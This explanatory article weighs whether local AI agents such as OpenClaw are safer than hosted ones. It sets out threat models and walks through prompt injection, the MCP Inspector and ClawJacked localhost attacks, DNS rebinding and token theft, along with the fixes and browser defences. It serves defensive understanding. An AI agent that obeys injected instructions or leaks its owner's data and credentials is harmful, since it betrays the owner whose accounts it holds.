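# Is running an AI agent locally safer than using a hosted one?

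## What runs where in a local agent and a hosted one

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, for example to read files, open web pages, run commands or send messages. The model only produces text. The program passes it content, carries out the tool calls in its output and displays the result. An agent is local if this program runs on a machine its user controls, and hosted if it runs on a company's servers and people use it through an account.

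Many people assume that local agents are low risk because they belong to the user and outsiders cannot reach them. OpenClaw, probably the best-known local agent, is a useful test of that assumption because its developers document its defaults in some detail.

OpenClaw is free and open source. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began it in November 2025 as Warelay, a small tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced its later names through the version history: CLAWDIS, Clawdbot, Moltbot and, from January 30, 2026, OpenClaw. Luz reported in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (2026) that around that time the project went from 9,000 to over 100,000 stars (users' bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub) in five days. In February Steinberger joined OpenAI and announced plans to hand the project to an independent foundation. Version 2.0 followed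 in August, with 933 contributors by OpenClaw's own count. Willison notes that "claw" has become a general word for agents that run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging apps and can work on a schedule.

### Four things the word "local" runs together

Someone who calls an agent local may mean that the model runs on their own computer, that the tools run there, that the keys stay there, or that nobody else can connect to it. Any one of these can easily be true without the others.

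OpenClaw can use a model on the owner's machine or call a cloud model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Its guided setup now looks for suitable local models in Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models at home, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. With a cloud model, every message goes to the company that provides it. OpenClaw's incognito mode keeps the conversation out of the normal transcript on the owner's disk, but the model provider still receives it.

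A local agent's tools act on the machine where the agent program runs, wherever the model runs. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenClaw's direct access to files, the command line, web browsers and application services. A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. OpenClaw has one, but the owner has to turn it on. The agent's working folder is not a substitute, since OpenClaw's documentation describes it as a default location and "not a hard sandbox". Commands on the owner's machine also run without an approval prompt by default, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes as intentional.

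Credentials include passwords, keys for paid services and access tokens, which let a program act in a user's account without the password. Anyone who copies a token can usually do the same until it expires or somebody cancels it. OpenClaw stores these credentials on the owner's disk. Its *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists files that hold the gateway's token, the WhatsApp login, the sign-ins for model providers and the transcripts of past sessions, which may contain passwords the owner pasted into a chat. Any program or user with access to those files can read the transcripts, and in some cases the agent can too. According to OpenClaw, hiding a key elsewhere in the software does not help if it also remains in plain text where the agent's file tools can reach it.

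The same folder holds tokens for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources. The maker of a calendar or code archive can offer its functions to many agents through MCP without writing a new connection for each. Hosted agents use MCP too. OpenAI's *Connected apps* points developers of ChatGPT apps to it.

Who can connect to an agent depends more on its settings than on where the machine is. A personal deployment serves one person and is meant to be used only from that person's own machine. In a networked deployment, other machines or people can reach the agent over an office network, a private network or the internet. The five setups below differ in all four respects.

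| Setup | Where the model runs | Where the tools run | Where the credentials sit | Who can connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a fully offline model | User's machine | User's machine | User's disk; no key for a model provider | Programs on the same machine |
| Local agent calling a cloud model | Model provider's servers | User's machine | User's disk, including the key for the model provider | Programs on the same machine; also paired devices and approved senders, if the owner adds them |
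| Self-installed agent on a rented server | Usually the model provider's servers | Rented server | Rented server's disk | The owner, through a private network or tunnel; anyone on the internet can try, if the agent listens on a public address |
| Hosted agent with connected accounts | Provider's servers | Virtual machine at the provider | Provider's systems | Anyone signed in to the user's account |
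| Local agent steered from a web account | Model provider's servers | User's machine | User's disk, plus the login to the web account | Anyone signed in to the web account, unless the user also requires a trusted device |

Even if its model runs offline, an agent that fetches mail or opens web pages is still online and takes in text written by other people. A rented server counts as local because the user administers it, but it is in somebody else's data centre and often has a public address. This setup is common enough that the documentation for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) has installation guides for Azure, DigitalOcean, Hetzner and several other hosts.

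Steering a local agent from a web account is probably the least familiar of the five. Anthropic offers this as Remote Control, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code. The agent program keeps running on the user's computer while the user types instructions on a website or a phone. The computer contacts Anthropic's servers to collect the instructions and accepts no incoming connections. Commands run on the computer and files stay there, but Anthropic stores the transcript, including a record of what the tools did. By default, a signed-in account is enough to control the agent, but the user can turn on a setting that restricts control to enrolled devices.

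A single product can also fall into two rows. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer tasks, runs in the cloud when people use it on the web or a phone. According to the OpenAI help page that Gruber (2026) quotes, in the desktop app it can also work with local files and programs if the user allows it.

### Inside OpenClaw

OpenClaw's central component is its gateway, which runs continuously, accepts connections from OpenClaw's apps and passes commands to the agent. It uses port 18789; a port is a number that tells the machine which of its programs a connection is for. In an ordinary installation, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, the gateway listens by default on localhost, also called loopback. Programs on the same machine use this address, usually written 127.0.0.1, to talk to each other, and other machines cannot reach it directly. Most of the confidence people place in local agents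 rests on this arrangement. The documented exception is container images, which package the program with everything it needs. They listen more widely, and the project tells owners to use authentication with them.

The desktop app, command line and browser dashboard connect to the gateway from the same machine. Companion apps on phones and other computers, which the project calls nodes, also connect to it and can let the agent use the device's camera, record its screen or read its location. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the owner must approve a new device, and the gateway then gives it a token for later connections. For convenience, the gateway can automatically approve connections from the same machine. For access from elsewhere, the project recommends a VPN (an encrypted private network) or an encrypted tunnel, and still requires approval.

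The agent can also receive messages through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, and iMessage. The gateway signs in to these services as a client, so a message can reach the agent without anyone outside connecting to the owner's machine. On most of these channels, an unknown sender gets a pairing code, and the agent does not process the message until the owner approves the sender.

The dashboard runs in a browser, so the web's security rules apply to it. An origin is the website a page came from, strictly the combination of protocol, host name and port. Under the same-origin policy, browsers stop a script from one origin reading data from another unless the other server permits it, which is why a recipe site cannot read the bank statement open in the next tab. This restriction does not cover WebSockets, which are lasting two-way connections between a page or program and a service.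 OpenClaw's apps use them to talk to the gateway. The browser sends the service the origin of each WebSocket connection, but relies on the service to reject unwanted ones. Luz, who leads research at Oasis Security, a company that sells access controls for agents, reported in February 2026 that a web page could use this gap to take over OpenClaw.

### One request through both

In an example task from OpenClaw, a man's brother asks him which iPad he bought for their father, and the agent searches the man's email for the receipt and sends the answer. Suppose the man gives the instruction from his phone, over Telegram, and wants the agent to send the answer by email.

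The message travels through Telegram's servers to the gateway on his computer, which checks that he is an approved sender. The program then combines the new message, earlier conversation and a description of the available tools, a step OpenClaw's *Agent loop* calls context assembly. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that with a cloud model, all of this goes to the model provider as an ordinary call over the internet. The model returns either a reply or a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and its settings. In this case, it returns a tool call to search his mailbox. The program on his computer runs the search with the mail credentials stored there, adds the emails it found to the context and sends everything to the provider again. The model then returns a tool call to email the brother. The program sends the email, reports back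 through Telegram and saves the transcript to disk.

The agent program, the keys and the transcript were at home, but the text of the emails still went to the model provider.

In ChatGPT Work, the man types his request on a website or in an app, and everything else happens on OpenAI's servers. The agent runs in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own disk and memory. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* reports that on the Pro plan this machine has 8 processors and 20 GB of memory. The agent searches his mailbox through a Gmail connection he authorised earlier. The credentials for that connection must be on OpenAI's side, because a new email can start a task even when his computer is off. Depending on his settings, OpenAI may ask for his approval before the agent reads or sends anything. The settings control only when he is asked, so to withdraw the agent's access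 he has to disconnect Gmail.

If the job needed a website, the hosted agent would use a remote browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, at its launch in July 2026 this browser worked only on public pages and could not sign in or pay. OpenClaw can operate a browser on the owner's machine, and that browser may already be signed in to the owner's accounts. But both agents can access the man's mailbox, and both pass whatever strangers have written to him to a model.

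### Who might attack, and how

That last step makes prompt injection possible, where someone puts text in content an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to disclose private information. The model receives the owner's request and the page as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

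Judging whether an agent is safe requires a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, by what route, and what they could gain. According to the threat model in OpenClaw's documentation, most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". Its advice is to assume that people can manipulate the model and to limit what a manipulated model can do. Four attackers matter most when comparing local and hosted agents.

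- A web page. Its code runs in the owner's browser, on the same machine as a local agent, and can try to contact services there. Success could mean control of the agent.
- The author of a document. This person connects to nothing. They write an email, a file or a comment, wait for an agent to read it, and rely on prompt injection. They can gain whatever the agent's tools and accounts allow.
- A stranger on the network. They need a port they can reach. A gateway on localhost gives them none, while in a networked deployment a password or token may be all that stands in the way.
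- An intruder at the provider. Someone who breaks into a company that hosts agents might get the conversations and access tokens of many customers at once. Owners of local agents with cloud models are exposed in part, through the text they send.

This leaves out theft of the laptop and malware already running under the owner's account. Both are real risks, but they threaten nearly everything on a computer, whether or not it runs an agent.

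### CVE numbers and severity scores

Much of the public record on such attacks consists of CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entries. Each CVE number identifies one publicly disclosed flaw, so that developers, researchers and owners know they are discussing the same one. A flaw can have a CVE number even if nobody has used it in an attack.

Many entries also carry a severity score from 0 to 10, where 7.0 and above is high and 9.0 and above is critical. The usual score, called the base score, depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs a login or some action by the victim, and how badly it damages the secrecy, integrity or availability of the system. It doesn't account for how many people run the affected version or what a particular owner has connected to it, so one person could lose a folder of test files and another a mailbox to the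 same flaw scored 8.8.

CVE counts are a poor way to compare the safety of local and hosted agents. When a flaw is found in software that people install themselves, each owner has to update, and a public CVE number helps them learn about it. A provider can fix its own servers without its customers doing anything, and often no CVE is published. Prompt injection distorts the count further. OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection as non-vulnerabilities unless they also show a bypass of its access rules or sandbox. There is a case for this policy, since no single patch will stop prompt injection, but if an owner loses private mail this way, there will probably be no CVE recording it.

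## Three answers to the question and the facts that divide them

People who have studied the question give three answers: that local agents are safer, that hosted agents are safer, and that location matters less than what an agent is allowed to read, do and send. Some have argued for more than one.

### Local is safer

When Steinberger announced the name OpenClaw, he contrasted the project with assistants whose data "lives on someone else's servers" and summarized the difference as "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data." The project has since added an argument about money. OpenClaw has no subscription or hosted version, and a non-profit foundation now runs it. By default, an installation sends the foundation only a daily version check, which the owner can turn off. Steinberger's employer, OpenAI, is one of the foundation's donors, but the foundation says its donors do not control the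 project.

Companies that make software for running models at home promise stricter privacy. Ollama's *Privacy Policy* states that the company does not see users' prompts or data when they run models locally. According to LM Studio's *Offline Operation*, the program needs the internet to find and download models but not to use them, and documents added to a chat stay on the machine. Users can check much of this themselves. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, suggests disconnecting the device and seeing whether the feature still works.

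The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik argues in *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk* that outsiders can hardly verify what a company does with prompts, and that its policies can change. EFF adds that thieves can steal whatever a company stores and that police can often get it with a subpoena or search warrant. Even "temporary" chats stay on the servers. When EFF last reviewed its guide in August 2026, Google kept them for 72 hours, and OpenAI and Anthropic for 30 days. Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* warns that personal data sent to a company's servers is open to reuse and misuse, including data about other people on the user's phone.

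A provider can also change the product itself. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic moved new tasks in Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, to the cloud for customers on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans. It removed the setting that had kept tasks on the user's computer, though existing tasks could finish there. Customers who had chosen to run the agent locally lost that option for new tasks, even though there had been no break-in or data leak.

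The security argument for local agents is that they have no shared store of data for an intruder to target. *SemaClaw* (2026), written by the developers of another local agent, argues that local storage puts what an agent has learned about its user outside "the attack surface of centralized service breaches". Owners can also inspect what they run. Anthropic, which sells hosted agents, accepts this for the tools that agents use. Its *How we contain Claude across products* points out that users can read the code of a locally installed tool and stay on one version, while the operator of a remote tool can change it after users have approved it. An owner who suspects trouble can also unplug the machine, although this does not cancel any access tokens that somebody has already copied.

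But much of this case is about models, not agents. Ollama's promise does not cover its cloud models, and LM Studio's agent, Bionic, can also use a cloud model. EFF says that a local model "tends to be the most privacy protecting way" to use AI, but warns that tools such as web search can pass data from a local model to third parties, and that many agents need access to the entire device. *SemaClaw* concedes that local storage is not the same as secure storage. The academic survey *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) concludes that running the agent oneself may ease worries about the provider but creates others, because one program has broad powers over the machine, keeps a lasting memory, combines data from separate parts of a person's life and loads plugins written by strangers.

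### Hosted is safer

People who prefer hosted agents tend to assume that somebody will eventually hijack the agent, and ask what else will be on the machine. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises companies to treat OpenClaw as untrusted code with lasting credentials and not to run it on a standard personal or work computer. On a managed platform, the provider maintains and updates the agent program. With a self-hosted agent, Microsoft says, "you are responsible for the blast radius", meaning the damage a failure can do.

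In June 2026, Microsoft called its Dev Box cloud workstations "a structurally safer place" than a personal laptop for experimental builds of AutoGen, its framework for systems of several agents. Dev Box comes with central device management and attack detection switched on. Microsoft has an interest in this advice because it sells Dev Box, but its reasoning is sound. A laptop usually holds its owner's files and logins, and a new cloud workstation doesn't have to. However, Microsoft also recommends Windows Sandbox for one-off experiments, which runs on the user's own PC and discards its contents when closed. For OpenClaw, it accepts a dedicated virtual machine or a separate physical computer. Its advice therefore supports isolation at least as much as hosting.

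Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes protections that a provider can build but few people would set up in full at home. Each cloud session gets its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. The sandbox cannot reach private network addresses, and all its outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that allows only approved destinations. Credentials inside the sandbox expire within hours. Tokens for connected services, such as a mailbox, never enter the sandbox, because Anthropic's servers call those services from outside it. A hijacked agent might still be able to request the mail, but it could not copy the token and give it to someone else.

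Willison (2025), who has no hosting to sell, reaches a similar conclusion. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, he told a meetup of coding-agent users that the best sandboxes run on "someone else's computer", since the worst that can happen is that an attacker takes over that computer. He added that source code can still leak. Most of his code is already public, so he has less to lose from a leak than someone whose agent reads their medical letters.

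Isolation also limits what a hosted agent can do. Anthropic says the damage Claude could do when running code in its chat service is "minimal, but so is the ceiling", because the agent has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files. Users can get more from a hosted agent by connecting accounts and folders to it, but each connection reduces its isolation. For example, a Cowork session in the cloud can open files in connected folders through the desktop app, and Anthropic's servers then process their contents.

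Providers also have to protect their customers from one another, a problem that someone running an agent alone on a laptop does not have. OpenClaw is not designed to solve it, since each gateway is meant for one person or for a team whose members trust each other.

### Permissions matter more than location

Willison also made the best-known argument for the third answer. He calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent with all three send out the private data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. An agent that reads and sends its owner's mail has all three whether it runs on a laptop or on OpenAI's servers. Willison considers it easy to restrict which files an agent can access but much harder to control its network connections,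 which a thief needs to get the data out.

The cryptographer Matthew Green reaches the same view by considering privacy in Cryptography Engineering's *Apples Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026). He discusses private inference, which is meant to stop the company running a model from seeing the data the model processes. Green thinks the technology probably does what its makers promise, but he considers that company "a very small piece of any agentic system".

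Green imagines an assistant arranging a business dinner for six. It reads its owner's messages to find out who is free and learns that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Sichuan pepper. The efficient way to find a restaurant is to send a search engine or a more powerful model a long list of facts about the guests. The company behind that service then has the facts, even though the private inference worked perfectly. Strangers could also steer the assistant through the emails and texts it reads. Green was writing about models in data centres, but the story would be the same if the model ran on the owner's laptop, because the data leaves in the search query.

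The makers of OpenClaw, the best-known local agent, give much the same advice. They say that no setup is "perfectly secure" and that owners should decide deliberately who can talk to the agent, where it may act and what it can touch, starting with the least access that works. "Permission" here has to mean a limit that software enforces. A prompt asking the user to approve each step is much weaker. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of such prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

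The weakness of this view is that an agent's permissions often depend on where it runs. An unrestricted agent on a laptop can open whatever its user can open unless the owner removes access, while one in a new virtual machine starts with access to almost nothing until the user adds more. Careful people could give both agents the same permissions, but most people probably keep roughly the default ones.

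### Where the model runs and where the program runs

PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI products, makes the most specific argument that the model's location does not matter. Its *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* (exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data to an outsider) places the weakness in the agent program, not the model. Data escapes when the program carelessly displays hostile output, fetches an address in it or runs a command from it.

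PromptArmor's example is a flaw it found in Ollama's chat window. The window rendered web code in a model's reply as part of the page instead of showing it as plain text, so a manipulated reply could make the window send data to an outside server. The fix had to be made in the chat window, whether the model ran locally or in a distant data centre. PromptArmor also lists 20 flaws in AI products and attributes none of them to where the model ran.

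Local models can still be useful if this answer is right. They remove the risk that a model provider suffers a breach or keeps the data, and they can satisfy rules about which country data must stay in. But the owner takes on the risks of running a model, such as malware hidden in a model file.

For an agent that reads strangers' mail, a local model could make a successful attack more likely. OpenClaw warns that smaller and older models resist prompt injection less well, and a model that fits on a home computer is usually smaller than the best cloud models. PromptArmor therefore goes a little too far in saying that the choice of model doesn't matter for the Ollama flaw, although a manipulated reply does the same harm whatever model produced it.

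The larger limit is that PromptArmor moves only the model and leaves the agent program where it is. Someone choosing between OpenClaw on a laptop and ChatGPT Work is choosing where the program runs. Suppose a document tricks both agents into running a harmful command. On an unprotected laptop, the command runs next to the owner's tax returns and browser logins, and perhaps within reach of other devices on the home network. In a provider's temporary machine, it can reach the files for that session and whatever the user has connected. Five of the 20 flaws PromptArmor lists put the victim's own device at risk, which can happen only if the program runs there or has a connection to it. A flaw that leaks emails through a chat window can do so equally well in either place. PromptArmor has shown that moving the model does not stop this kind of theft, but not whether moving the program limits the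 damage.

### Four questions of fact

Few people dispute that running a model on the owner's machine keeps prompts away from model providers, at least until a tool sends something out. The disagreement about agents is over four questions that evidence can help answer.

One fact that divides the answers is whether localhost keeps outsiders out. By default, OpenClaw's gateway requires a token or password even from programs on the same machine. If attacks on local services are rare or work only with unusual settings, that would favour local agents, but if an ordinary web page can get through, hosted agents would be safer in this respect because they don't need a gateway on the user's laptop. Microsoft warns that localhost "stops being a trust boundary" when an agent can both browse the web and talk to privileged services on its own machine. If most of the danger comes from that combination,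 permissions matter more than where the agent runs, since an owner could remove either ability without moving the agent.

Another question is whether malicious documents do less harm when an agent runs locally. OpenClaw acknowledges that a document can steer an agent even if only its owner can send it messages, so the comparison depends on what happens afterwards. If the same email extracts the same data from both kinds of agent, where the agent runs matters little. If hijacked local agents often take files and passwords from elsewhere on the computer, hosting is safer. The case for local agents would need evidence that running an agent locally makes it harder to steer or stops the data from leaving.

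The damage from one break-in depends on how much each victim loses and how many victims there are. Local agents look safer if a break-in at a provider exposes the conversations and working tokens of many customers at once. Hosted agents look safer if providers keep customers' data apart and tokens out of intruders' reach, while a break-in on a laptop exposes nearly everything its owner has. If losses in both places depend mainly on which accounts people had connected, that supports the view that permissions matter more than where the agent runs.

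A breach affecting a million customers is far worse overall than the loss of one person's files, but each customer's risk depends on their own chance of being a victim and on what they would lose. Local agents run on separate machines, but many of them run the same code, so one flaw could let an attacker into a large number of them.

The last question is whether owners or providers configure and repair agents better. Local agents would look safer if most owners kept safe defaults and updated promptly. Hosted agents would look safer if many owners left theirs open to the internet or ran versions with known flaws for months, while providers fixed theirs in days. However, a provider's mistakes can reach every customer at once, as can its repairs. If the main mistake of both owners and providers is giving agents more access than they need, changing where the agent runs will not fix it. The comparison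 must also be with ordinary owners, because we can learn little from a security engineer's carefully isolated OpenClaw about the one a neighbour installed over a weekend.

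## Can a web page reach an agent that listens only on its own machine?

A service that listens only on localhost refuses connections from other machines, but a browser runs a web page's code on the visitor's own computer. If that code opens a connection to 127.0.0.1, the connection starts and ends on the same machine. It never passes through the home router, and it comes from the same network address as a connection from the owner's command line.

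Legitimate companies use this route too. In *Web Weirdness*, ericlaw (2023) describes how the login page of Fidelity Investments, an American broker, tries to open WebSocket connections to a series of ports on the customer's machine. Labels in the page's code show that some of these ports are for VNC, a system for controlling a computer remotely. The purpose is probably to detect fraud, since a customer who has let a stranger control their computer may be about to lose money. In Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026), a discussion among developers of the open-source code underlying Chrome and Edge, the engineer Hubert Chao cites evidence that websites use such connection attempts to detect fraud and abuse.

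A web page can often send requests to a local agent despite the browser's same-origin policy, which restricts what the page can read. If the request alone makes the agent do something, such as run a command, the attacker doesn't need to see the reply. Security researchers call this cross-site request forgery. Over a WebSocket, the page can also read the replies, and according to Luz, most WebSocket services never check which site a connection comes from.

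### MCP Inspector, 0.0.0.0 Day and DNS rebinding

One of the first serious cases in AI software involved MCP Inspector, Anthropic's official developer tool for testing MCP servers, which offer functions to agents. The developer works in a browser page while a proxy runs in the background. The proxy starts the server under test by running a command on the developer's machine, then passes messages to it. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy required no password or token and would run a command for anyone who could connect.

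Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, showed that a web page could send the proxy such a request. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running commands on someone else's computer.) A developer who opened the wrong blog post while the Inspector was running could lose control of the whole machine. Following the official quickstart instructions automatically started the proxy with these settings. The Inspector's documentation told developers to run it only on trusted networks such as localhost, but this did not protect them from a page in their own browser.

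Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, used a browser fault that it had publicised in 2024 as 0.0.0.0 Day. The address 0.0.0.0 is a placeholder in network software, but some operating systems send connections to it back to the same machine. Browsers did not treat it as equivalent to localhost, so a public page could use it to get past restrictions on local addresses. Lumelsky says that the fault is 19 years old and that Chromium and Firefox still had not fixed it in June 2025.

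The same attack also worked through DNS rebinding. DNS translates a site's name into a numerical address, and the site's owner controls which address the name points to. A malicious site can give its real address while the page loads and then change it to 127.0.0.1. Browsers identify an origin by its name, which hasn't changed, so the browser treats the local service as part of the malicious site and lets the page read the service's replies. A simple defence is for the local service to check the site name included in each request and refuse any request with an unfamiliar name.

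Anthropic first heard of the flaw from another researcher on March 26, 2025, and Oligo reported it on April 18. The public record, OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), followed on June 13 with a severity score of 9.4. Version 0.14.1 creates a random token for each session, refuses requests without it, and checks the origin and site name of each request. Jupyter, a popular programming tool that runs in the browser, already used session tokens similarly. Lumelsky praises both projects for making this the default, because many others rely on people to read a warning in the documentation.

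The score of 9.4 measures how severe an attack could be for someone who had the Inspector running. Most people have never installed it, and developers need it only while they are testing. A personal agent is exposed for longer, because its gateway has to run all the time to receive messages.

### ClawJacked

OpenClaw's gateway did require a password or token. On February 26, 2026, Oasis Security disclosed an attack that could get past the password, which soon became known as ClawJacked. Luz traces it to three decisions in the gateway's design:

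- The gateway checked a connection's origin only if the client identified itself as the dashboard or the web chat, which run in a browser. OpenClaw's command line and phone apps do not, so the developers saw no need to check them. But a web page could simply identify itself as one of those other clients. The browser still sent the page's true origin, and the gateway ignored it.
- The gateway classed any connection from 127.0.0.1 as local and registered new devices from there without asking the owner.
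- It also exempted local connections from its limit on wrong passwords. Anyone else got ten attempts a minute and a five-minute lockout for exceeding that. Failed attempts from the same machine did not count, and the gateway did not record them.

Each decision makes sense when the owner is typing in a terminal. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the vulnerability to the assumption behind these decisions, that anything on the same machine can be trusted. But the browser is also on that machine, and it runs code from every site the owner visits.

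In Oasis's laboratory, a page made more than 300 guesses a second, fast enough to try a list of 10,000 common passwords in about 33 seconds. If the ordinary limit had applied, an attacker making ten guesses a minute would have needed nearly 17 hours to try the same list. An attacker who triggered the lockout after every ten guesses would have needed at least 83 hours. The owner would also have had to leave the page open all that time.

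| Passwords to try | No limit (300 a second) | Ten a minute | Ten at a time, with a five-minute lockout after each batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 10,000 | 33 seconds | 17 hours | 3.5 days |
| 100,000 | 5.6 minutes | 7 days | 35 days |
| All 2.8 trillion eight-character combinations of lower-case letters and digits | 300 years | 540,000 years | 2.7 million years |

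The limit would not have protected an owner whose password was among the ten most common. A password of eight random characters was fairly safe even without the limit, as the bottom row shows. OpenClaw's tokens are long random strings, so guessing one was never realistic.

OpenClaw's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), calls the flaw "serious, but conditional". The attack worked only if the owner used a guessable password instead of a token and opened a malicious page. Oasis's claim that any website could silently take full control of a developer's agent was therefore true only of installations with a weak password, and neither Oasis nor OpenClaw says how many there were.

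Where the attack worked, it gave the page administrator access. The attacker could read old conversations, give the agent instructions, change its settings and list the owner's other connected devices. They could also add scheduled tasks that would keep running after the owner closed the tab. The gateway hid stored keys when it displayed its settings, but an attacker could tell the agent to look for keys elsewhere, such as in the owner's Slack messages. Oasis showed that an unrelated website could hold a conversation with the agent without the user seeing anything. It did not report carrying out the most serious actions it describes, such as copying files from connected devices, but the access it obtained would allow them.

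OpenClaw released a fix, version 2026.2.25, less than 24 hours after Oasis reported the flaw. The gateway now checks the origin of all direct browser connections and limits their password attempts, even on the same machine. It also no longer registers browser clients without asking, except for the dashboard. However, attackers could still use fake device tokens to get around the limit on password attempts, which again put weak passwords at risk, according to GCVE (2026), a public database of flaws. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.3.31.

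OSV lists two severity scores for ClawJacked, 7.5 and 5.7, which differ partly in where the attack is assumed to come from. It counts as a network attack in the higher score, because the malicious page comes over the network, and as a local attack in the lower one, because the connection to the gateway is local. An owner who filters alerts by severity could therefore see either a high-priority flaw or a medium one.

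### Two flaws under one number

The CVE number for ClawJacked is CVE-2026-32025. Some news coverage, including Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Agents*, instead gives CVE-2026-25253, which belongs to an earlier OpenClaw flaw. The US government's National Vulnerability Database published its entry, *CVE-2026-32025 Detail*, on March 19, three weeks after Oasis's disclosure. The entry describes the password guessing and the fix in version 2026.2.25. MITRE's *CVE-2026-32025*, the underlying record, credits "luz-oasis" with the report.

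In the earlier flaw, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), OpenClaw's dashboard accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address automatically and sent the owner's stored token. A malicious link could therefore send the token to an attacker, who could use it to connect to the real gateway, loosen the agent's restrictions and run commands. A long random token gave no protection because the attacker didn't have to guess it. Listening only on localhost didn't help either, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection. GitLab rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

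NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) dates from February 1, before Oasis published anything, and gives 2026.1.29 as the first safe version. An owner who mistakenly looked up ClawJacked under that number could conclude that 2026.1.29 was safe, although the password attack worked on every version up to 2026.2.24.

### Other OpenClaw flaws of the same kind

OpenClaw fixed several related flaws in the same month. One was in Browser Relay, an optional extension. NVD (2026) reports that the extension's local connection required no token, so a website could connect to it, steal the cookies that keep people signed in and run code in their other tabs. OpenClaw fixed this flaw in version 2026.2.1.

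Another flaw was in the local service the agent uses to control a browser. A malicious site could exploit the flaw to open tabs, start or stop the browser and change cookies. NVD's *CVE-2026-26317 Detail* notes that listening on localhost "does not prevent browser-initiated requests from malicious origins". Since version 2026.2.14, the service has rejected requests to change anything if they show signs of coming from another site.

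A third entry from NVD (2026) concerns a browser-control function that required no login before version 2026.2.12. The entry lists programs on the same machine and people on the local network as possible attackers, but not websites, so it is only a partial match. The cause was similar, though, since the function accepted commands without checking who sent them.

Counting those for ClawJacked and the stolen token, OpenClaw released five such fixes in the four weeks from January 29 to February 25, according to its version numbers, which are dates. The cluster probably reflects attention as much as quality, since OpenClaw had just become famous and researchers were examining it closely. The fixes were also fairly simple, mostly a token or an origin check that developers of ordinary websites would have included from the start. It is more worrying that the same omission turned up so often in different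 parts of one program. Each new feature that listens on localhost needs its own checks, and a developer who thinks of localhost as private can easily forget them.

### Local Network Access

Browser makers have begun to restrict web pages' access to programs on the user's own machine with a feature called Local Network Access. WICG's draft standard, *Local Network Access*, divides addresses into three groups: loopback addresses, which lead to the machine itself; local addresses, such as a home printer's or router's; and public addresses, which are all the rest. A public website needs the user's permission to contact a local or loopback address, and a site on a local network, such as an office's, needs permission to contact a loopback address.

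Only pages loaded over an encrypted connection can ask for permission. Chrome's announcement (2025) defines a loopback request by its destination, however the address is written. The check should therefore catch DNS rebinding, because changing a domain's DNS record doesn't hide where the request goes. It should probably also catch requests to 0.0.0.0.

Chrome offered the feature for testing in June 2025 and turned it on for ordinary requests in version 142 that October. Edge followed in version 143. The feature did not yet cover WebSockets, so a page could still connect to OpenClaw's gateway in February 2026 without any prompt. Chrome's developers had postponed adding them several times while they discussed the change with affected companies, and they proposed the final launch on February 19, a week before Oasis's disclosure. Their usage counter showed local WebSocket connections at roughly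 0.1%, though fraud checks probably inflate that figure. Chrome 147, which Chrome (2026) dates to April 7, added prompts for WebSockets and for WebTransport, a newer kind of lasting connection.

Firefox followed a few months later. Mozilla started with people who had chosen its strictest tracking protection, then extended the feature gradually from version 151, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026). Mozilla's *153.0 Firefox Release* (2026) announced on July 21 that the restrictions were on by default for all users. Luz wrote in February that Firefox's version already checked WebSockets, but the developer smayya, in *[LNA] Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, describes Firefox as skipping them until a change made for version 154. CyberInsider reported that change when version 154 came out in August.

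Safari has no such prompt but was the safest of the major browsers against ClawJacked. It blocks encrypted pages from opening unencrypted connections, even to the same machine, and local services such as OpenClaw's gateway normally use unencrypted connections. Web standards allow these connections to localhost because traffic that never leaves the computer cannot be intercepted over the network. Developers of Safari's engine acknowledge in a WebKit discussion that it does not follow the standard here and that some legitimate applications fail as a result.

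Work on the full feature in Safari has been slow. Reno opened the task in January 2023 (*Implement Local Network Access*, 2023). Gower submitted part of the code in July 2026 and noted that "no native permission prompt exists yet" (*Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*, 2026). Releasebot's copy of Apple's notes for Safari 27.1, released in October, does not mention a prompt (*Safari Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

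| Browser | Ordinary requests to localhost | WebSockets to localhost | A remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
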